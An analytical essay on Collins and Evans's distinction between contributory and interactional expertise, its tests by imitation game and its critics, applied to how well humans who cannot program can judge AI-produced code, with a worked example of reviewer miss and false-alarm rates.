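# Contributory and interactional expertise in judging AI-produced work

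## What it takes to judge work one cannot do

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field well enough to add to it. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a field, which people gain by talking at length with those who practise it. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, introduced the terms in 2002 as part of a theory about who should have a say in technical decisions. The distinction matters whenever people approve work they cannot do themselves, as managers, peer reviewers and auditors often must. People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems are increasingly in the same position.

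Programming offers a clear case. In *I don't write code anymore*, McCreary (2026) describes giving up writing code after 25 years. In late 2025 he gave an AI system only tedious tasks and read every line it produced. Early in 2026 he wrote the tests himself (small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended) and told the system to make them pass. By spring the system was writing the tests as well, and he reviewed its code before merging it into the project. Now he barely looks at the code, and AI does the reviewing too. Quigley's *We don't write code anymore* reports on a team of engineers, each with at least ten years' experience, who still review proposed changes. One of them estimated that 1% of the code is still written by hand.

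In the spring, McCreary had to make a decision about a change on his screen that he had not written. He had 25 years of programming experience to draw on, whereas a manager who had spent those years talking to programmers without ever programming would have only those conversations. The question here is how much worse the manager would do, and at which parts of the task.

### From beer mats to contributory expertise

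Collins and Evans place their two main kinds of expertise at the top of a longer ladder, part of what they call the Periodic Table of Expertises. The lower rungs require only a general education and a willingness to read. The upper two also require the field's tacit knowledge, which the publisher's summary of Collins and Evans's *Rethinking Expertise* describes as knowledge that we have but cannot explain. A cyclist, for example, keeps her balance without being able to say how. Scientists and programmers have much knowledge of this kind, and Collins (2016) argues in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that newcomers acquire it by joining the social life of a field.

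Beer-mat knowledge is at the bottom. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of the 2007 book, describes it as enough to answer questions in a pub quiz. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a set of reading notes on the table, gives the example of someone who knows the rule for moving a bishop but is not a chess player.

Popular understanding comes from serious journalism and popular books. Someone who has read a good book on black holes can explain roughly what they are and why physicists believe they exist. The reading notes restrict this kind of knowledge to settled science, and Collins and Evans give a reason in *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Popular accounts condense and simplify the science and leave out the doubts, so people at some distance from a dispute become certain sooner than the specialists inside it.

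Primary source knowledge comes from reading the professional literature. It is the most deceptive level, because the reader has read the same papers as the experts. Martin Weinel's study of Thabo Mbeki, summarised on Cardiff University's *Publications* page, describes a case where relying on it went badly wrong. Mbeki, then president of South Africa, read some papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and decided to bar it from the public health sector as a means of preventing mothers from passing HIV to their children. Mainstream scientists accepted that the drug worked for this purpose, but a few mavericks did not. Weinel argues that Mbeki's reading led him to present the mavericks' claims as a serious contribution to the debate.

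Mbeki did not know how specialists regarded the papers. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) gives a smaller example. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that linked his early claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Gravitational-wave physicists ignored it. An outsider reading the journal could not have known this, because the paper looked like any other.

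Interactional experts do know such things, because they have spent years in the company of people who know them. Collins is his own main example. He has followed gravitational-wave physics for more than 40 years, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he went to most of the field's conferences and emailed physicists continually. By the late 1990s he could hold technical conversations with them, though he had never built apparatus, done the calculations or helped to write the physics papers. He had learned a practice language, the way of speaking that belongs to a particular practice, including its unstated judgements.

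Collins and Evans have tightened this definition over time. In 2002 they required only that a person could "interact interestingly with participants" and carry out a sociological analysis. They now reject that wording as too weak, partly because it might admit people who merely hold strong and engaging views about a science. They also point out that practitioners speak the practice language too, so they call someone who has a field's language but has never practised it a special interactional expert. Their boldest claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that such a person could in principle match a practitioner in any test conducted in language alone. They have examined this claim with imitation games, in which a judge tries to tell the two apart by their answers.

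Contributory expertise, the highest level, does not depend on certificates. The standard example is a group of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whom the sociologist Brian Wynne studied after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their land. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how hill sheep behave and how rainwater moves on the fells. Collins and Evans hold that the farmers' expertise in some respects exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice.

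Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, concede that they still cannot say where interactional expertise ends and contributory expertise begins for literary critics, or for peer reviewers and committee members, who mostly talk and yet plainly contribute. They regard this as a borderline puzzle with no serious practical consequences. That seems too relaxed when the subject is judging work, since reviewers are among the people they cannot place. A review of the book in American Scientist objects that the scheme makes sense when one specialty is unquestionably relevant to a problem, but less sense when several contend. Judging an AI-written change to a hospital's billing software, for example, could require knowledge of programming, accounting and health law, and a reviewer might have a different level of expertise in each.

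### Four tasks that go by the name of judging

Judging work covers at least four tasks, and a person may be good at one and poor at another. Two of them are ranking finished pieces and finding errors. This report calls these two evaluative judgement, which means telling good work from bad, whether or not one could have produced it. The other two are deciding whether to act on the work and judging the worker instead of the work.

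People who cannot do a kind of work seem to have their strongest claim to judge it when the task is ranking. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* says that an architect can recommend tiles without ever having laid one, because she has experience of the conventions by which people judge tiling. A critic of Collins and Evans's work asked who was competent to judge Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which the Tate Gallery had exhibited as art. Collins and Evans accepted that art critics might be better judges than artists, because art exists to be experienced and critics specialise in experiencing it. They thought science was probably different, and that the people who do it have a stronger claim to judge it. Software falls between the two. Users experience a program's screens and speed, and a practised user may rank two versions very well on those, but no user experiences the security hole in the code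 underneath. A ranking also does not show whether the better piece is good enough to use.

To find errors, a judge has to understand a particular piece of work well enough to say what is wrong with it. Collins tried something like this in 2000 in an argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, so only the extra length was still needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which strengthens the light inside the instrument. Barish said no, and explained that the large instrument would need more light. Collins then asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, though he classed it as technical noise, which was boring and hard work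 but not fundamental.

This was a good performance for someone who had never done any physics, but it is weaker evidence that Collins could find errors than it first appears. He based his case on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, so a practitioner had already done much of the work of finding them. The exchange does show that Collins understood the objection well enough to press it in live conversation against an expert who was pushing back. A reviewer alone with an AI system's output may have no such practitioner to consult.

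Judging work is separate from deciding whether to act on that judgement. Collins wrote afterwards that he was not really contradicting Barish, because nothing depended on his own opinion, whereas Barish had to act and take responsibility for the result. Collins and colleagues conclude that in many circumstances a purely interactional expert should not hold the power that goes with a professional's responsibility. A correct view of the work does not settle the decision either. They imagine that strong gravitational waves, which physicists have good reason to think do not exist, could cause cancer in people who live near power lines. The physicists' estimate of how likely the waves are would not change, but a government might reasonably take precautions. Similarly, a reviewer who puts the chance of a fault in some new code at 4% might approve it for an office lunch rota but refuse it for a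 payment system. She needs to know how much harm a failure would do, which even the best programmer in the building may not know.

People who cannot assess the work at all often assess whoever made it. This is one form of meta-expertise, the ability to judge experts or their claims rather than do their work. Collins and Evans call it discrimination. It involves asking whether the person making a claim has relevant experience, belongs to the right networks, or has made unreliable claims before, and whether the claim is suspiciously self-serving. Answering these questions takes little scientific knowledge, and it can work where credentials would mislead. Martin Fleischmann, a co-founder of cold fusion research, was extremely well qualified and went on believing in cold fusion, while most people who followed the news knew that scientists had tested it and rejected it.

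Some of these questions apply poorly to AI systems, which have no career or professional circle in the usual sense, but the question of track record applies better. An overseer can learn from many past outputs how often a system fails at a certain kind of task, though not which of today's outputs is bad. Over his year, McCreary appears to have moved from reading each line for errors to relying on a worker he had come to trust. That may be sensible if the record is good and new tasks resemble the old ones. But it is a different task from review, and skill at finding errors in code helps with it only indirectly.

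### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Error-finding is the easiest of the four tasks to quantify. A judge's miss rate is the share of flawed work she passes, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound work she rejects. Both rates are necessary because a judge can get a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by passing everything.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 pieces of work, of which 50 are flawed. A reviewer catches 30% of the flawed pieces and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

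| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 15 | 95 | 110 |
| Reviewer passes | 35 | 855 | 890 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Before review, 5% of the work was flawed. Of the 890 pieces she passes, 35 (3.9%) are flawed. Her review has lowered the share of flawed work by only about one percentage point, and somebody must now recheck or throw away the 95 sound pieces she flagged.

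The general formula is short. If b is the share of work that is flawed to begin with, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flawed work among what passes is

bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

This is lower than b only when the reviewer's catch rate, 1 − m, exceeds her false-alarm rate. A reviewer who rejected one piece in ten at random would have a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 10% each, and would leave the error rate at 5%. In the example, catching more flaws would reduce the error rate more than avoiding false alarms would. If the reviewer raised no false alarms but still missed 70% of the flaws, the error rate after review would be 3.6%. If she raised as many false alarms as before but caught 90% of the flaws, it would fall to 0.6%.

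Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The reviewer judges 870 of 1,000 pieces correctly, or 87%, but a colleague who approved everything unread would be right 95% of the time, because 95% of the pieces deserve approval.

The balance shifts again when the AI system gets better. If only 10 pieces in 1,000 are flawed and the reviewer's ability stays the same, she rejects 102 pieces, of which 3 are flawed. Someone who sees that 99 of her 102 objections were groundless may well conclude that review is a waste of time, although she is as able as before and still misses 7 flawed pieces. The two rates also treat all flaws alike, so a reviewer who catches every misspelling and misses every security hole can have a low miss rate.

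A reviewer cannot calculate her miss rate from her own records. They would show 110 rejections and 890 approvals, and rechecking the rejections would reveal only her false alarms. To count the 35 misses, somebody has to find out which approved pieces were flawed, by having a stronger judge check a sample, planting known errors in advance, or checking outcomes, such as by running the program to see whether it works.

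## Interactional expertise and how it has been tested

Collins and Evans argue that a person who has only talked about a practice can understand it as well as practitioners do "when it comes to making technical judgements". If they are right, a manager who had spent 25 years talking to programmers might find errors in code about as well as McCreary would. They support the claim with a philosophical argument, Collins's experience among physicists and a series of imitation games, none of which measured a miss rate.

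### Separating language from practice

The argument begins with a remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins and Evans attribute this to lions living among other lions. A group's concepts grow out of what its members do together, and what they do depends partly on their bodies. Lions' knees do not bend like ours, so a society of talking lions would not have our concept of a chair. But if people raised a single cub that could converse, it could learn to recognise chairs and talk about them as they do, without ever sitting on one.

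Collins and Evans's separation principle holds that a community needs both language and practice to form its understanding of the world, but an individual may acquire that understanding from the language alone. If nobody played tennis, there would be no tennis talk to learn. While the talk goes on, a non-player can learn from it without playing, though Collins and Evans suspect that her command of it would decay if she lost touch with players. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, similarly argued that a language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have as a group, but one person can learn it without having such a body.

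In this principle, Collins and Evans use "understanding" to mean only what a person can show in conversation or in answer to questions. They accept that nobody learns to serve in tennis by talking about it. They use "language" to mean spoken exchange, including the tacit knowledge it depends on, which takes years among practitioners to acquire.

Collins adds that practitioners depend on talk far more than they may realise. A newcomer to gravitational-wave physics learns one or two narrow specialties, such as designing the suspensions for a detector's mirrors, and never practises the others. She relies on what she has learned from talking to colleagues to coordinate with them. Compared with her, an outsider who only talks lacks one specialty out of many, so Collins concludes that he is "not much worse off than the novice". This is a persuasive account of how specialists work together, but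 it is less persuasive about judging, because someone who has built one part of a detector has seen at first hand how apparatus goes wrong.

The first human case came out of a dispute about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers could not act intelligently because they have no bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI pioneer, replied with the example of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, but Sacks reported that she spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat that Madeleine had learned her community's concepts through its talk, though he still thought that computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them. Dreyfus and a fellow philosopher, Evan Selinger, objected that she did have a body, with a front and a back. Collins and Evans warn that Sacks is not a reliable source here,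 since he was writing for a different purpose. Madeleine's fluency was also in everyday speech, which is very different from the language of a technical specialty.

### The strong interactional hypothesis

In 2007 Collins and Evans proposed an extreme form of the principle, the strong interactional hypothesis. In Collins's later wording, it holds that nobody could tell a person with "maximal interactional expertise" from a contributory expert "in any test involving linguistic discourse alone". The 2007 version is about the level of fluency a person can attain, and includes the qualifier "in principle". Collins illustrates the hypothesis with someone who has been blind and in a wheelchair since birth. By talking to tennis players at length, this person could in principle come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player.

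Collins and Evans call the hypothesis a bold conjecture, a term from the philosopher Karl Popper. They mean that it is worth testing because it is such a strong claim, and that it may be false. They did not really believe it in 2007, when they began testing people who had been blind from a very early age. They hoped to find where it failed, and were surprised when they did not. They have since accepted that it needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops. Collins draws a comparison with feral children, who never learn to speak fluently, and suggests that the claim should cover people who became unable to take part in a practice early in life, but not people who have been unable to from birth.

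The hypothesis is hard to test. The experimenter has to show that anyone who fails had every opportunity to learn the language, and that anyone who passes learned it only from talk. Collins and Evans admit that both conditions are rare. A defender can therefore answer almost any failure by saying that the person needed more immersion, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute than a bold conjecture should be.

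It also offers little reassurance to actual overseers, few of whom have maximal interactional expertise in anything they do not practise. Collins and Evans suggest that people who claim interactional expertise should imagine taking an imitation game on the technical substance of the field, and they expect most to conclude that they would fail. It is then useful to ask which kinds of question they could not answer, and whether those gaps undermine what they want to say about the field. A manager could ask herself the same things before approving code.

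### Imitation games between groups

In the usual imitation game, three people sit apart and exchange typed messages. The judge and one of the other players belong to the group whose expertise is at issue, and the third player pretends to belong to it. The judge makes up questions, typically six to eight, and then decides which player is pretending.

Collins and Evans began using the game to study interactional expertise in 2004, with colour-blindness and perfect pitch (the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison). Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour, so on the theory they should pass as colour-perceivers. People without perfect pitch seldom hear much talk from those who have it, so they should be poor at pretending to have it. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Hall, 2006) reported that judges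 could not distinguish players well socialised in a group's language from full members of the group, but could pick out players who were not well socialised in it. The researchers attributed the colour-blind players' success to lifelong immersion in the language of colour-perceivers, in a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008).

Without the comparison with the poorly socialised players, the judges' failure to spot colour-blind players could simply mean that they asked easy questions. Collins had met a similar problem in the late 1980s, when he tried to show that women were better than men at detecting men pretending to be women, and failed. With a more refined version of the game, he and Evans later found that both male and female judges could identify the pretender more often than chance. The earlier games had been too "noisy" to show much.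 A small game in which nobody spots the pretender could also have been too noisy.

The best-known figures come from the games with blind people. Blind players passed as sighted 86% of the time, whereas sighted players passed as blind 13% of the time. Collins and Evans had predicted that blind players would do better, because blind people talk to sighted people constantly while most sighted people rarely talk to blind people. Collins notes that there were few participants.

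Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, ran a different version and got a different result. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a road at a junction with traffic lights, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. One blind speaker explained at length how they listened to the traffic, followed the kerb and lined up with a guide dog. When pretending to be sighted, the same person described watching the walk sign and making eye contact with a turning driver. The researchers showed the 32 descriptions, one at a time, to 221 judges, who decided whether each was genuine.

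As in the earlier games, sighted people did not pass as blind, but this time blind people did not pass as sighted either. The wide gap between the two groups in the original games had almost gone. Arsal and colleagues scored the judges on d′, which is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as the judge gets better at telling genuine descriptions from pretended ones. Blind judges scored 0.94 when the pretenders were sighted, and sighted judges scored 0.67 when the pretenders were blind. A judge with no bias towards either answer would be right about 68% of the time with the first score and 63% with the second.

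This is not a straightforward refutation. Each group had only eight speakers, and the blind speakers always gave their genuine description first, while the sighted speakers always pretended first. Crossing a road also depends on sight more directly than most topics a judge might raise. On the other hand, the judges could not ask their own questions or follow up on answers, which should have helped the pretenders. Arsal and colleagues also point out that some people in the original games played several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent. The 86% figure needs more caution than its frequent use as an illustration suggests, though the finding that sighted people are poor at pretending to be blind has held up.

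Collins and Evans have since used the game on a much larger scale. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* describes a five-year project that uses it to compare societies, funded by a European Research Council grant of about €2.26 million. The researchers run around 200 games at a time on subjects such as religion and sexuality, and treat a high pass rate as a sign that one group understands another. In South Africa, Collins reports, white players understood black people much better than black players understood white people. He had no firm explanation, and noted that scholars had argued for the opposite pattern in the United States. The South African result suggests that living alongside a group only roughly predicts how well someone will learn its language.

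### Collins as a physicist

Collins also took the test himself, in gravitational-wave physics, a field few outsiders can discuss. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) dates his contact with gravitational-wave physicists to 1972, when he interviewed eight of them for his doctorate. More than 30 years later, one of these physicists set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them by email through a go-between. Nine other physicists, knowing that one set of answers was his, read both sets and tried to identify it.

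To answer the questions, Collins had to reason about how the instruments work, and jargon alone would not have helped him much. Rivelles (2006), in *Another hoax in physics?*, gives three of them. One was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky. Another was whether, after a burst of waves has passed, a metal bar detector keeps ringing and the mirrors of an interferometer (a detector that uses light) keep swinging. The third was whether a radio wave could affect an interferometer in the same way as a gravitational wave if the end mirrors carried equal and opposite electric charges.

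Collins reports that seven of the nine judges could not tell him from the physicist and that the other two took him for the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news agency's summary of Jim Giles's story in *Nature*, gives the same figures. Two physicists, Rivelles and Orzel (2006, *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro*), wrote instead that seven of the nine chose Collins, and Rivelles added that one chose the real physicist. Collins's count seems safer because it matches the summary of the *Nature* story. On either count, at most one of the nine judges correctly identified the physicist.

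Rivelles also mentions a second panel of eight researchers, mainly from the humanities. Five picked the real physicist, two picked Collins and one could not decide. Rivelles took this as a sign that they had done much better than the physicists. But if seven people guessed at random between the two, there would be about a 23% chance that five or more were right.

The organisers barred mathematical questions, which is the most serious limit on the result. Collins and Evans defend the rule by arguing that physicists do not do mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers, and that many hardly need it at all. The Physics World reviewer found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. Orzel similarly complained that Collins could describe the basic features of the field but, like Orzel himself, could not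 calculate the signal from an unusual pair of colliding neutron stars.

To keep the judges focused on technical substance, the organisers also excluded personal questions, such as who had supervised a player's doctorate, and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. But Orzel reports that judges preferred Collins's answers because they contained no mathematics, and that the physicist's heavier jargon sounded like someone trying too hard to impress. If that is right, some judges were relying on their idea of how a physicist sounds. The test also had only one pretender, one physicist and nine judges, so a different physicist might have produced a different result.

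### The argument with Barish

Collins's argument with Barish, LIGO's director, is better evidence of Collins's understanding, because he had to respond to an expert in real time. Barish claimed that LIGO's extra length would provide the remaining improvement in sensitivity. This looked decisive, since LIGO needed to be about a hundred times as sensitive as the prototype and was a hundred times as long.

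When Collins annotated the transcript for his book, he stopped at this point and asked readers to work out what he should say next. He told them that if they could not, they had less interactional expertise than he did, however well they felt they understood the science. His own answer was the question about power recycling. Later he cited a claim by Barish's predecessor, Robbie Vogt, that unexpected noise appeared whenever the interferometer's configuration changed. Barish again classed such noise as technical.

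This is a harder test than following an explanation, since the reader has to notice what the explanation leaves out. Someone who reads an AI system's account of why its code is correct faces a similar difficulty. But Collins had Spero's arguments to work from. When he later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, he disagreed with the physicists and got into another heated argument. Collins and Evans now describe that attempt as futile and perhaps misguided. The two episodes suggest, but don't prove, that fluency helps more in pressing a technical objection than in finding one.

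Collins left the decision to Barish for reasons that he and Evans called sociological rather than epistemological, meaning that they concerned Collins's position and not the quality of his understanding. He wrote that decisions in such an esoteric science should stay with the core set, the specialists at the centre of the work. He wanted his book to change how people think about scientific judgement, but not to interfere with the physicists' own judgements. An overseer of AI, by contrast, has to approve or reject the work herself, often after spending much less time among practitioners than Collins did.

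### Knowing what the specialists ignore

Most people have far less interactional expertise than Collins, so he and Evans have tried to define the minimum that counts. They did this in reply to Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy, who proposed in 2014 returning to the looser wording of 2002. Collins and Evans object that, under that wording, parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism could count as interactional experts. The parents had seen their children's symptoms up close and had an enormous stake in the question, but this did not teach them how medical scientists assess evidence about vaccines.

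The proposed minimum for interactional expertise is knowing, without a formal explanation, which publications the specialists take seriously. The model case is Weber's 1996 paper on gamma-ray bursts, which an interactional expert would have known to ignore. Collins and Evans also recommend asking how long a person has spent in the specialists' company. Fieldworkers more often have one or two years than the ten Collins had.

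This is a sensible way to exclude people who have only read about a field, but it tests whether they know the community's verdict. A person can know that everyone ignores a paper without being able to find the mistake in it. Also, when an AI system has just written a proof or a program, specialists have not yet formed an opinion of it for an interactional expert to pick up. She may know what they think of the methods it uses, but otherwise she has to examine the work herself.

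### Sounding like an expert and finding errors

In an imitation game, the non-practitioner writes answers and practitioners judge them, whereas a non-practitioner who reviews work is the judge. Collins had to write seven answers that physicists would accept, but a reviewer may have to search hundreds of lines of code without being told where to look. The judges in the game were also trying to decide who wrote each answer, and a wrong answer can still sound like a physicist's. A reader of Rivelles's post asked whether Collins's and the physicist's answers were correct, which the voting figures don't show.

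The judges in Arsal and colleagues' experiment come somewhat closer to reviewers. They included 39 orientation and mobility specialists, sighted professionals who work in the education and rehabilitation of blind people and had 13 years' experience on average. At telling blind people's descriptions from sighted imitations, the specialists scored 0.68, blind judges 0.94, and sighted people with little contact with the blind 0.44. The scores fall in the order one would expect if long contact helps and direct experience helps more, but the gap between the specialists and the other sighted judges was not statistically significant (p = 0.076), so the experiment does not establish that the specialists' years of contact helped. The length of the descriptions may have helped all the judges, since the genuine ones averaged 338 words and the imitations 184.

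Even these judges were sorting genuine speakers from pretenders, and nobody asked them whether a described way of crossing the road was safe. An experimenter could have given Collins a test of that kind without much difficulty, by altering some of the physicist's answers to make them false, mixing them with correct ones, and comparing Collins's miss rate and false-alarm rate with those of the nine physicists.

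## Whether interactional expertise is a distinct kind of knowledge

In 2004 Collins proposed that interactional expertise is a third kind of knowledge, between formal propositions and bodily skill. A proposition is something people can write down, such as the rule for moving a bishop, and bodily skill is what a cyclist has. Collins's case depends on three premises:

1. Fluency in a practice language includes tacit knowledge, so nobody can learn it from textbooks alone.
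2. People can become fluent by talking with practitioners, without doing what the practitioners do.
3. Fluent people understand the practice well enough to make sound technical judgements about it.

Interactional expertise is a distinct kind of knowledge only if three premises hold. Learning it must take more than textbooks, or it would just be a large stock of propositions. People must be able to acquire it without practising, or it would be a by-product of bodily skill. And fluent people must understand the practice well enough to judge it, or they would only be good mimics. Most of the published argument has been about the first two premises, but the third matters most to someone who has to approve an AI system's work.

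### Learning a field in a classroom

In 2014 Goddiksen questioned whether people need to spend time among practitioners to gain interactional expertise. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015) summarize the argument and reply to it in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*. Goddiksen argued that physics students learn the vocabulary of their subject from lecturers and teaching assistants, often with little contact with leading researchers, and pick up the tricks of the trade by doing exercises. Goddiksen concluded that they can gain at least a basic interactional expertise this way, and saw no reason in principle why someone could not gain it from the research literature alone.

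Reyes-Galindo and Duarte concede much of this. Following Collins, they divide tacit knowledge into three types. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but happen not to, such as a step in a textbook problem that isn't obvious but that a determined student can work out alone. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a trained body has, and a lone learner could in theory acquire it by copying skilled performances. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it only by taking part in the group's life. It includes knowing which papers to take seriously, which Mbeki did not know. Collins and Evans add that students in a classroom learn classroom science, which differs from research at the frontier.

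The reply is convincing about relevance, but a reviewer also has to judge whether the work is correct. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, citing Collins, say that an interactional expert like Collins is more likely than a half-trained physics student to identify a relevant problem in gravitational-wave physics, "though perhaps not a relevant solution". This is a large concession, because reviewers mostly read solutions. The student might notice that a derivation is missing a factor of two, while Collins might know that nobody in the field needs the derivation. If so, spending time among practitioners would prepare people to catch different errors than classroom training would.

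### Whether understanding needs a body

The oldest objection concerns the body. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argued that Collins misunderstood what it is to have a body, and that his sociological perspective made the mistake worse. They said he treated the body as merely the sum of its parts. If they are right, a disabled person's fluency is not evidence that the body hardly matters, since she still experiences the world through her own body.

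Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) continued the argument in the four-part *Interactional expertise and embodiment*. Selinger granted that Collins's evidence about learning through talk was valuable, but challenged him to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins accepted that he had shown rather less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but maintained that Selinger's argument still required only a vestigial body. He thought it more useful to ask how much people can extrapolate from limited senses, and whether more minimal bodies make them harder to socialise. Dreyfus thought that both men had a point, but that Collins still neglected the importance of bodily engagement for full understanding.

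A year later, Collins (2008) narrowed the disagreement in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*. Everyone involved believed that intelligence requires tacit knowledge that nobody can acquire by formal means. Dreyfus emphasised having a body and Collins emphasised being embedded in a society, so the key question might be how much of a body someone needs to become embedded. Collins later argued in *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2016) that language is at least as important to people's understanding as bodily practice, and often more so.

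Selinger's challenge matters for whether a machine could have interactional expertise, but it has little bearing on how well a human reviewer judges, since the reviewer has a body and learned her first language in the usual way. Dreyfus's objection does apply to her, because she may never have engaged with the practice she is reviewing. But "bodily engagement" poorly describes what she lacks in a field like programming, where the bodily part is mostly typing. A manager who has never programmed can type, but she hasn't had the experience of writing code she believed was correct and finding out that it was not. She could therefore be missing something important even if Collins is entirely right about bodies.

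### Talking, watching and doing

Rodrigo Ribeiro shifted the argument from the role of the body to the role of practice. He took his doctorate under Collins and Evans, helped write their paper on colour-blindness, and later spent a year working with Dreyfus. He distinguished between learning a practice through talk alone, through talk while close enough to see it (which he calls physical contiguity), and by doing it. In 2016 he and Lima argued that people's type of immersion determines what they can understand. They found "not a single example" of someone who had gained interactional expertise through talk alone.

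Collins and Evans (2016) distinguish what is necessary from what is efficient in their reply to Ribeiro and Lima, *A thousand words is worth a picture*. Ribeiro and Lima had reported that trainees found it helpful to visit their future workplace and that translators felt they learned from getting close to the work, which does not surprise Collins and Evans. The training programmes that offered only limited immersion were not meant to produce fluent speakers, so their results do not show what much longer conversation could achieve. People who get closer to a practice also tend to hear more talk about it, so the effects of closeness and talk are hard to separate.

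Collins and Evans's main counterexample comes from the imitation games with blind people. A sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two out. A blind player pretending to be sighted answered that tennis players are not usually in line with the line, and that even a line judge could not see a difference as small as one millimetre. The player had lost their sight early in life, so had presumably never watched adult tennis. Collins and Evans admit that the experiment was not perfect but think it came close to a test of learning from talk alone. The answer is plausible, but someone could work it out from the size of a millimetre and a little geometry. A question about how a heavily sliced ball bounces would have tested the player's understanding of tennis better.

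Ribeiro also pointed out that Collins spent a lot of time around gravitational-wave detectors. Collins and Evans doubt that this taught him much physics. A visitor sees concrete covers, insulated tubes and a control room full of displays, most of which Collins says he does not understand. This supports their argument that looking at the apparatus contributed little to his fluency. It also suggests a limit on his judgement, since he cannot use displays he does not understand to check whether the detector is working properly.

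On one visit Collins did learn something technical. TAMA, a detector in Tokyo, had unexplained noise, which many people blamed on light scattered from the inside of its beam tube. Collins's host told him this was wrong, because people could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. When Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, later repeated the scattered-light explanation, Collins changed Sanders's mind by describing the test. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself. He and Evans argue that this makes no difference, because Sanders certainly had not shaken it and was convinced by a description alone.

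This is the most useful case in the dispute for studying evaluative judgement, because a non-physicist corrected a mistaken belief held by the manager of a major physics project. But Collins had learned both the test and its interpretation from his host. He did more than repeat the correction, since he understood it and knew when it was relevant, but he had not found the error himself. His argument with Barish had the same limitation.

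The reply doesn't refute Ribeiro and Lima's weaker claim, which is more useful to overseers than the stronger one. Collins and Evans need only show that talk could be enough in principle, given unlimited time, but a manager with six months to prepare has to decide how to use them. If a month of writing small programs would improve her reviews as much as a year of conversation, she should write the programs, even if they aren't necessary.

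The two sides also disagree about what imitation games measure. Ribeiro and Lima argue that a good judge knows how the other group sees her own. For example, colour-perceivers wrongly believe that colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, and colour-blind people know this. A colour-blind judge can therefore ask about traffic lights to catch a colour-perceiver who is pretending to be colour-blind. Collins and Evans accept that the judge affects the result, but say that her knowledge of the other group is itself interactional expertise. They add that the pretender must still give plausible answers. Even so, a pass that depends partly on the judge is weaker evidence that the pretender understands the practice.

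### Whether fluent people judge soundly

In *Virtual diversity*, the most recent restatement, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) make the premise about judgement explicit, writing that interactional expertise confers "enough understanding of the practices to make sound judgements". As Collins had before, they base their argument on how specialists coordinate with colleagues whose jobs they have never done.

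But coordinating with someone is different from checking their work. An engineer who hangs a detector's mirrors has to know how heavy they will be, what could damage them and when they will arrive. She can do her job well while trusting that a colleague has polished them properly. A team organised like this could run smoothly for years even if none of its members could find an error in another's specialty.

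The 2024 article also lists conditions for acquiring interactional expertise. The practitioners must be willing to let the outsider into their social lives, and she needs the resources to stay a long time. They must also have a rich language for the aspect of their expertise that she wants to learn. Her ability to find errors may therefore depend on how much they talk about errors. If experienced reviewers notice when something looks wrong but rarely discuss how they noticed, an outsider could become fluent in almost everything else and still miss the errors they catch.

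Kalinin (2023) argues in *Studies of Expertise and Experience as a Way to Overcome the Crisis* that the concept of interactional expertise depends on linguistic reductionism, meaning that it reduces too much of social life to language. He doubts that it can help to explain society as a whole. Collins and Evans had invited this criticism in 2015 by claiming that interactional expertise holds large parts of society together, though they recognised that the concept was in danger of covering all language. Even if it fails as a theory of society, the concept could still accurately describe what a well-informed manager knows about programming.

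### Who should count as an interactional expert

Some critics accept the premises but want to change who qualifies as an interactional expert. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object to using success in an imitation game as the criterion. They believe that outsiders are valuable because they bring different perspectives, so a test that people pass by sounding like insiders may exclude the most useful ones. They would return to the looser wording of 2002 and also recognise that such people can contribute to the science directly.

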